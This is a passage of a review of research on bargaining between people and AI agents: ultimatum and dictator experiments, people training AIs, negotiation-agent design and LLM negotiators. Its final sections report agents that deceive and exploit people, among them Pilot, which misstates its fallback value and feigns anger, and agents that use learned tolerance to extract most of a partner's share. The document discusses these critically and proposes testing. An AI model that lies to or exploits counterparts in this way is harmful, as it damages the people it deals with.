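Proposers offered about 6 per cent less when ChatGPT would answer for the responder. In a questionnaire, participants said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person. Proposers may also have expected ChatGPT to accept less. Tailoring ChatGPT's decisions to the preferences of the person it represented made no difference to how others treated it. However, participants made one decision with a human partner and one with ChatGPT, and this direct comparison may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

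Participants who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected others to delegate to ChatGPT. People in this condition delegated 41 per cent of the time. The 2004 results might therefore hold even when people are unsure whether the agent is human.

How people respond to a machine's offers is less clear. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) report in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that most earlier studies found people more willing to accept unfair offers from a computer than from a person. The usual explanation, which Alan Sanfey and colleagues proposed in 2003, is that a low offer from a computer is less insulting because the computer has no intentions. However, a 2013 experiment by Elena Torta and colleagues found people less willing to accept unfair offers from a computer than from a person.

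Recent studies have not settled the matter. Treiman and colleagues ran two experiments of their own, with nearly 550 people in total. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, compared human opponents with several kinds of algorithm. Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, had people play 21 rounds against an AI or a human partner. The findings on low offers are as follows:

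| Study | How people treated low offers from a machine, compared with a person's |
|---|---|
| Most earlier studies | Accepted them more often |
| Torta and colleagues | Refused them more often |
| Treiman and colleagues | No significant difference |
| Ozkes and colleagues | Generally no difference |
| Borthakur and colleagues | Refused them more often |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Demanded very slightly more |

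Part of the disagreement may depend on who gets the computer's share. Inequity aversion requires another person to compare oneself with, so a responder who dislikes being behind has no reason to refuse a low offer if nobody receives the computer's share. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, a real person received the computer's share, and the lowest offers responders would accept were almost the same as with a human proposer. Ozkes and colleagues also found that people were more willing to give up higher payoffs when a human benefited from the algorithm's earnings.

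This cannot explain some results, such as the higher refusal rates Borthakur and colleagues found. Treiman and colleagues suggest that presentation also matters. They showed both kinds of partner as anonymous outlines on a screen. Some earlier experiments used real people or photographs, which may have made a human's unfair offer more upsetting.

People's views about what is acceptable add a further complication. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people to rate how socially appropriate various decisions were, with a bonus for matching the most common answer. The method therefore measures what people think others approve of, not what they would do themselves.

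In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated how appropriate it was to choose each of the 11 whole-pound divisions of ten pounds in a dictator game. They rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both a human and a language model acting on a human's behalf. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions, including the equal one, as less appropriate when the model made them. The largest gap was 0.21, for giving the other player four pounds. The scale had four evenly spaced answers from −1 to 1, so this gap is about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers.

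In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated refusals in an ultimatum game. They thought it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer from a language model than from a person. But they rated refusing an offer of more than half as 0.12 to 0.17 more appropriate, on the same scale, when it came from a model rather than a person. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people disapprove of a model that gives away too much of its owner's money. They also found no objection to a model that refuses offers on someone's behalf.

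Building an agent around these ratings would be premature, because Borthakur and colleagues observed actual decisions and found that people were less likely to refuse a generous offer from an AI than from a human. The experiments also differ in other ways, since one asked about a single offer and the other involved 21 rounds. Still, the ratings are a reason to test generous offers as well as low ones, because an acceptance model with a positive weight on the responder's gain may predict that a more generous offer is always more likely to be accepted.

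How people respond to a machine also depends on how it behaves and where they live. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 people exchanged messages with language-model agents and then played social dilemmas with them. Each agent had a selfish, cooperative or fair personality. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as they did with other people.

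*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States, using a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma. The American participants cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. A designer who tested only Americans could therefore wrongly expect people in Japan to cooperate less with AI agents.

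### People who know they are training an AI

People have an added reason to reject offers when a negotiator learns from their responses. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people responded to offers in an ultimatum game, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, those participants changed their responses to teach the AI to make fair offers. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

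The 2023 paper by Treiman and colleagues describes two such experiments. Each person responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another participant. Those in the training group saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder that an AI would learn from their answers. In the first experiment, they expected to meet this AI in a later session, and they refused offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, by about a third of a standard deviation.

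People may have refused unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. To test this, the researchers told one group in the second experiment that only other people would meet the AI. This group refused unfair offers about as often as the group that expected to meet the AI, and both differed from the control group by about two thirds of a standard deviation, so personal gain cannot be the whole explanation. But refusing cost very little. Participants received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so refusing three dollars meant a one-in-24 chance of losing 15 cents.

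To see how this biases a learned model, let u(x) be the responder's ordinary utility from accepting offer x, and v(x) the value they place on teaching the AI that x is unacceptable. They lose v(x) if they accept, so the probability of acceptance becomes

P(accept | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − v(x))))

Suppose u is 1 and v is 1.5. The responder would normally accept the offer 73 per cent of the time, but does so only 38 per cent of the time while training the AI. We can estimate the difference between u and v from the data, but not each one separately. If v is larger for less equal offers, the extra refusals will cause a model without v to overestimate the responder's dislike of inequality.

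In Fehr and Schmidt's function, for example, someone with an α of 0.5 accepts any offer of at least $2.50 out of $10. If the same person rejects everything below $4 to train the AI, the estimated α will be 2. An agent that uses this estimate will offer $4 when $2.50 would have been enough. The person intended this result, but the estimate is a poor guide to what people accept when they aren't trying to train an AI.

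Collecting new data from the same people would not necessarily remove the bias. In the 2024 study, Treiman and colleagues invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept responding as they had during training. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If so, the learned model may predict these people fairly well but still be wrong about everyone else.

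### What to measure again in a new setting

A change in how often people accept offers does not always change which offer is best. Suppose an agent that follows the expected-score rule is splitting ten dollars with responders who accept three dollars 60 per cent of the time and five dollars 95 per cent of the time. The agent earns 4.20 dollars on average by offering three and 4.75 by offering five. If disclosing that the agent is a program cut each acceptance rate by a tenth of its value, these averages would fall to 3.78 and 4.28 dollars, so the agent should still offer five.

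The best offer can change when some acceptance rates move more than others. If higher stakes raised acceptance of the lower offer to 85 per cent, that offer would earn an average of 5.95 dollars on the same ten-dollar scale. The agent should then switch to it, since an equal split would earn only 5 dollars even if responders always accepted it. The designer therefore has to measure acceptance separately across the whole range of offers, including very generous ones and low ones that people rarely make, rather than rely on an overall rate. The test should use the real stakes and tell people as much about the agent as its eventual users will know.

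Such measurements need more data than most Colored Trails experiments collected. A researcher needs about 350 independent responses in each setting to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70 to 60 per cent. The original acceptance model had only 192 responses for all offers combined. Old weights can still serve as a starting point, but a few dozen new responses would reveal only large changes.

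If the agent also has to predict bids, the designer needs to record offers made through the actual interface, both at first and after people have had some practice. If the agent learns from its users, the designer also needs responses from people who have never trained it and who know their answers will not be used for training. Comparing these responses with the users' would show how much of the users' apparent preference for fairness is an attempt to influence the agent.

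## Designing and testing agents that bargain with people

After measuring how people respond to offers, designers need a rule for turning those measurements into the agent's behaviour. The agent can make the offers a person would make, or those that score best against people. Designers must also decide whose score counts and how far the agent should adapt to a partner who turns out to be generous or unreliable.

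### Imitating people or maximising against them

An imitator makes the offer that is most likely under its bid model. A maximiser, such as the 2004 Colored Trails agent or SIGAL, makes the offer with the highest expected score under its acceptance model. Imitators copy people's mistakes, so they miss the good trades that people overlook. Maximisers can find those trades, but errors in the acceptance model reduce their performance more, as Ficici and Pfeffer's three-player test suggested.

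In *Optimal Bargaining on Ebay Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Green and Plunkett combined the two approaches by having a maximising agent learn to bargain on eBay against neural networks trained to imitate human buyers and sellers. An agent that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than real people could give it, so they recommend the method for markets where data are plentiful and experiments are infeasible.

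*The Science of the Deal* (2022) reports that the resulting agent opens lower than human buyers and bargains for longer. As a seller, it also uses offers to judge how desirable the item is, which human sellers fail to do.

With this method, an error in the simulated bargainers can look like skill in the agent. If the simulated sellers are more tolerant of low opening offers than real sellers are, the agent learns to open low and does well when tested against the same simulated sellers. The records also come from a market without such agents, and sellers might respond differently if many buyers began to open low and hold out.

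### Whose score counts

The choice of objective changes how the players split the gains in the game tabulated in the first section. Suppose the responder would accept any of the three offers. The 2010 article by Gal and colleagues gives the responder's score under the equilibrium offer as 160, five points higher than in that table. With this score, the equilibrium offer gives the proposer a gain of 105 and the responder a gain of 10. The offer that equalizes final scores gives them 95 and 20, and the Nash bargaining offer gives them 75 and 40.

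| What the agent maximises | Offer it makes |
|---|---|
| Its own gain | Equilibrium |
| Joint gain | Any of the three (115 each) |
| Joint gain minus the gap in final scores | Equal scores |
| Joint gain minus the gap in gains | Nash bargaining |
| Product of the gains | Nash bargaining |

*Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) tested agents with selfish and less selfish objectives on people. The agents negotiated contracts with six optional clauses. Each clause was worth a positive or negative number of points to each side, and neither side knew the other's values. The two sides took turns proposing which clauses to include until one repeated the other's proposal or they had made 30 offers.

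The agents learned by reinforcement learning, playing many games and adjusting their behaviour to earn more reward. A selfish agent's reward was its own score. A prosocial agent also received its own score, but only for deals that gave both sides a positive score and where no other deal would have raised one side's score without lowering the other's. It received a penalty for any other deal. The researchers trained one agent of each kind against a selfish partner and another against a prosocial partner, which produced four agents. A fifth, the meta agent, chose which of the four to follow at each turn, and its reward was the joint score.

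The researchers then had 38 of their colleagues play against all five. A score of 1 is the best possible:

| Agent | Trained against | Ended in a deal | Agent's average score | Person's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 74% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 93% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
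| Meta | All four | 88% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Being selfish raised the agents' average scores by at most 0.04 and lowered people's by between 0.13 and 0.23. The paper does not state whether these averages include failed negotiations. If they leave them out, the first agent earned about 0.44 per game (0.61 × 0.72) and the third about 0.53, so being selfish may have lowered the agents' scores too.

Sunder and colleagues told people to maximise their own scores, but rewarded them for each game in which they outscored the agent. Someone who wanted the reward should have refused a deal worth 0.6 to them and 0.7 to the agent. Some of the failed negotiations with selfish agents may therefore reflect the reward rather than a dislike of unfair deals.

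The meta agent outscored people in 47 per cent of deals and lost in 45 per cent. Sunder and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent partly emulates human behaviour, but two negotiators can have similar scores and make quite different offers. Against the other four agents, it always began selfishly and became more generous later, following a learned schedule of concessions without adapting to its partner.

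Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents without any human data. They started a pool with one simple strategy, then repeatedly trained a new strategy to do well against a mixture of those in the pool and added it. During a negotiation, the agent estimates the partner's preferences, looks several moves ahead, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the partner is following each strategy. The strategies in the pool play the same role as the human types in the Colored Trails models.

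The test game was Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player, but they value the items differently and cannot see each other's values. They have up to ten turns to agree, and get nothing if they fail. The researchers trained more than 100 agents, picked four according to how they played against other agents, and added a fifth that had learned only by playing against itself. In 547 games against 129 people, the average scores were:

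| Agent | Person's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against itself | 5.86 | 6.50 |
| Competitive, first | 5.14 | 5.49 |
| Competitive, second | 6.00 | 5.54 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 |

People playing one another averaged 6.93, which none of the agents matched. The competitive agents, chosen for their high scores against other programs, earned the least against people. Compared with the agent trained against itself, the fair agent earned half a point less, which could be due to chance, but left people 1.5 points better off, which is clearly more than chance.

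An agent's objective poorly predicts how it will treat people. The fair and cooperative agents maximised the product of the two players' scores when they looked ahead. The first competitive agent used an inequity-averse score, yet it left people with less than any other agent did.

### Adapting to a partner who can break promises

Deals were binding in all these games, but Gal and colleagues designed an agent called PURB (Personality Based) for a version of Colored Trails in which they were not. The players negotiate, and each then decides how many of the promised chips to send without seeing what the other sends. Either player can promise three chips and send none. The players then move one square and negotiate again.

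PURB keeps two measures of its partner. Helpfulness is the share of the partner's proposals that offer more chips than they request. Reliability is the number of chips the partner sends divided by the number promised, averaged over the agreements so far. A partner who promises four chips and sends one has a reliability of 0.25. If they keep the next promise in full, it rises to 0.625.

The agent combines its own expected score, the partner's expected score and these measures in a social utility function. The more cooperative the partner has been, the more weight PURB gives to the partner's score. The researchers set the weights by hand and added rules about keeping promises:

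- If reliability is above two thirds, PURB sends everything it promised.
- If reliability is below one third, it normally sends nothing.
- In between, its behaviour depends on who needs whom. If the promised chips would let the partner reach the goal without further help, PURB may hold back just enough to keep the partner dependent.

PURB starts by keeping its promises, so that cooperation can develop. But a game has so few exchanges that one broken promise can put a partner in the lowest category. If PURB then sends nothing, a partner who broke the promise by mistake has reason to stop cooperating too.

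Fifty-four computer science students played against PURB or against one another, knowing only that their partner might be a computer. The average scores were:

| Player's position | PURB against people | People against people |
|---|---|---|
| Both players need each other | 163 | 131 |
| Can reach the goal alone | 187 | 181 |
| Needs the other player's help | 82 | 102 |
| All games | 143 | 136 |

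Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. In that row's games, PURB reached the goal 90 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for people. Its offers in those games were worth more to both sides than human offers, so part of its advantage probably came from finding better trades.

PURB was also more reliable than people, scoring 0.81 against 0.49 on a score-based measure of reliability, and accepted fewer offers (38 per cent against 53). Since PURB combines trade-finding, hand-set weights and rules about promises, the experiment cannot show how much adapting to the partner contributed. A version of PURB with fixed measures of its partner would have been a useful comparison. The article also compares PURB's scores with those of people playing each other, but does not give the scores of the people who played against PURB.

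A later variant kept a separate measure for each of three partners and outscored all of them over 5,040 games. The result supports tracking partners separately, but those partners were programs, some written by students, so it doesn't show how people would react.

### People, language models and a Bayesian agent

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of negotiator in a chip-trading game with no board. Each of three players starts with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player's value for any other colour is private and lies between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90, both gain when the first swaps a blue chip for one of the second's green chips. Each player makes three proposals, and the other two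 accept or refuse each one. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade.

The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games with two, three or four colours and kept what they gained. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Bayesian agent then played from the same starting positions, each only with copies of itself. The researchers scored each group by dividing its total gain by the largest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off.

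| Group | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours | Proposer's average gain from accepted trades (three colours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 |

The article's text gives the Bayesian agents' range as 74 to 80 per cent, but its table has 73 per cent for four colours. Their lead over people was statistically significant with three and four colours, but not with two.

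People and GPT-4o did about equally well but traded differently. In accepted three-colour trades, people offered about one chip for each chip they requested, whereas GPT-4o offered 1.8. Other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted these generous terms. But the copies often committed their chips early and could not take better trades later. People more often passed up profitable trades that were open to them. In a survey, people mentioned maximising profit about twice as often as collaborating, but neither strategy was associated with higher earnings.

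The Bayesian agent proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, assuming that others accept any trade that benefits them. It uses the same assumption to learn from refusals. Suppose it offers 4 green chips for 5 blue ones and another player refuses. The green chips are together worth two dollars, so the agent concludes that the player values each blue chip at 40 cents or more, and permanently rules out anything lower.

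With other Bayesian agents, this inference is always correct, because they accept any trade that benefits them. A person who values blue chips at 20 cents would gain a dollar from the trade, but might refuse because giving five chips for four seems unfair. The agent would then rule out the true value. If the same person later accepted 3 green chips for 5 blue ones, no possible value would fit both answers.

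The results therefore don't show that the Bayesian agent would beat people. They also measure a group's total gain, which doesn't rise when an agent takes a larger share from its partners. The agent might still do well against people, because people in this game cannot see how much a proposer gains, and in accepted three-colour trades the Bayesian agents offered 0.94 chips for each chip requested, close to the even exchange that people favour. Only a test in mixed groups could show whether it would.

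The scores for the language models are out of date, since both versions date from May 2024. The scores also depend on the software surrounding the models. Qian and colleagues found that the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than people and mostly offered one-for-one chip trades. In a follow-up experiment, agents built on the same model with more elaborate prompts outperformed human traders.

### Bargaining through a language model

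That follow-up, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), let people use the improved agent. In groups of three, 243 people played the chip game three times, with a different kind of help each time. An advisor suggested trades, a coach commented on the player's own proposals, and a delegate acted for the player. On every turn, players could ignore the help and play by themselves.

Participants liked the advisor best (44 per cent) and the delegate much less (19 per cent), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gain. The model's proposals created more joint gain than human ones in all three conditions. With the advisor and coach, however, people often changed or ignored the model's proposals and went back to ordinary human trades, while the delegate's proposals did not go through this step.

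Much of the benefit went to players who did not use the delegate. They gained 21.6 per cent more when someone else in the group used it, because they received better proposals. The evidence that delegating helped the person who did it was only suggestive. That could discourage people from delegating, even if everyone would be better off if more people did.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, people delegated all their bargaining to AI agents. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell, their prices and their preferred style, and the answers became their agent's instructions. According to TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers*, the agents closed deals without asking for approval in four parallel markets, one of which led to real exchanges. In two of the markets, each participant's agent had an even chance of being Claude Haiku 4.5 or the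 more capable Opus 4.5.

VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and the deals were worth over $4,000, or about $22 each. Sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are more than a tenth of the average price, yet participants did not clearly notice when they had the weaker agent. People who delegate see only their own agent's deals, so a poor negotiator is hard to recognise.

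A good model of the other side doesn't guarantee good bargaining. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents information about their partner's preferences, which the agents interpreted correctly early on but which did not reliably get them better deals. The agents often gave the partner something valuable without asking for what was worth most to them, and the opening offers largely determined the final terms. A designer could use a language model to read the messages and an explicit rule, such as the expected-score rule, to choose the offer. Qian and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, with people reviewing the final decisions.

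Few studies have yet tested agents directly against people. In *PieArena* (2026), students negotiated with language-model agents and reached a deal in 92 per cent of 89 sessions in one scenario and 93 per cent of 55 in another. Reaching agreement is evidently not the main difficulty, but deal rates don't show who got the better terms.

Tests in English may not be enough either. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had older models play ultimatum games with one another. The models accepted 93 per cent of proposals in English but 84 per cent in Gujarati.

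### Using a model of someone against them

An agent that knows how much unfairness a person will tolerate can offer exactly that much. Take the ten-dollar ultimatum game and Fehr and Schmidt's mix of types. An agent that knows only the mix does best by offering everybody 3.33 dollars. One that knows each responder's α can offer each person the least they would accept:

| Responder's α | Share of people | Receives if the agent knows only the mix | Receives if the agent knows α |
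|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $3.33 | Almost nothing |
| 0.5 | 30% | $3.33 | $2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | Nothing (refuses) | $4.44 |
| Average | | $3.00 | $2.19 |

The agent's average earnings rise from 6.00 to 7.81 dollars. Nobody refuses, so the second agent looks better by the usual measures of deal rate and score. Most of the extra money comes from the people who mind unfairness least. No agent could do this so precisely at a first meeting, because models predict individuals poorly, but one that deals with the same person repeatedly could get closer.

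Some agents already use findings from psychology in this way. In *Pilot*, Chawla and Lucas (2020) describe an agent of the same name that won a contest for programs that negotiate with people. Pilot gets its partner to reveal preferences first, relying on evidence that people tend to answer truthfully. It talks about creating value for both sides to make the partner more cooperative, and then asks for a favour. If asked about its own fallback, Pilot claims one worth 1.5 times the true value. In the last of three negotiations, it displays anger when the partner rejects its offers, to try to win concessions.

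Making a good impression on the human partner also counted in the contest, and Pilot was designed to do this. People can like an agent that has misled them, so their satisfaction is weak protection.

Similar tactics also work on language models. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) found that pretending to be desperate raised an agent's payoff by 20 per cent against GPT-4, a model long superseded. Qian and colleagues warn that people who recognise an overly generous agent may bargain harder against it, and that repeated contact with greedy agents could weaken people's norms of fairness.

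One proposed remedy is to disclose that an agent is an AI. This lets people decide how far to trust what the agent tells them, but it can lower the earnings of the person the agent represents. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three, in which any two could agree on how to divide 12 points. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less. They were in slightly fewer agreements (83.5 per cent against 88.2), but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join.

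Telling participants that the AI was acting for a person hardly reduced the AI label's disadvantage, which was 14.8 pence a round with that description and 16.0 pence without it, though the data do not quite rule out a small benefit. If disclosure is voluntary, users therefore have a reason to hide their agents. The disadvantage might be smaller if everyone disclosed, since groups in which all players had the AI label earned only about 5 per cent less than groups with none. The players labelled as AI were people, and real agents may bargain differently.

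Telling people that they are bargaining with a program doesn't prevent the pricing in the table above, because they still don't know what it has learned about them. The agent's owner would have to disclose that the agent uses a person's past answers to set offers, or stop it from doing so. If the agent used only the population mix, it would go back to offering 3.33 dollars, and more people would refuse.

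Adding a fairness term to the agent's objective directly limits how much it tries to take. In the Deal or No Deal experiment, the fair agent left people with more than another person would have, with little apparent loss to itself. But the first competitive agent also had such a term, and people did badly against it. When an agent bargains for a user, whatever it gives away comes out of the user's share, so users would need to know about the term and agree to it.

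Testers can measure what happens to the human, whatever the agent's objective. Li and colleagues recommend thorough testing, ideally by a third party, and a controlled study with people before anyone deploys such agents. Qian and colleagues want tests to cover an agent's deals and score, as well as how it negotiates and whether it respects people's norms and tolerance for risk.

A natural standard for judging an agent is how much people earn when they bargain with one another. People earned 15 per cent less against the agent trained only by playing itself than against a human partner, and 7 per cent more against the fair agent. Averages like these can still hide exploitation. In the ten-dollar example, the average responder loses 81 cents, but the most tolerant 30 per cent lose nearly everything. Anyone testing an agent therefore needs to report results for the most tolerant responders separately.
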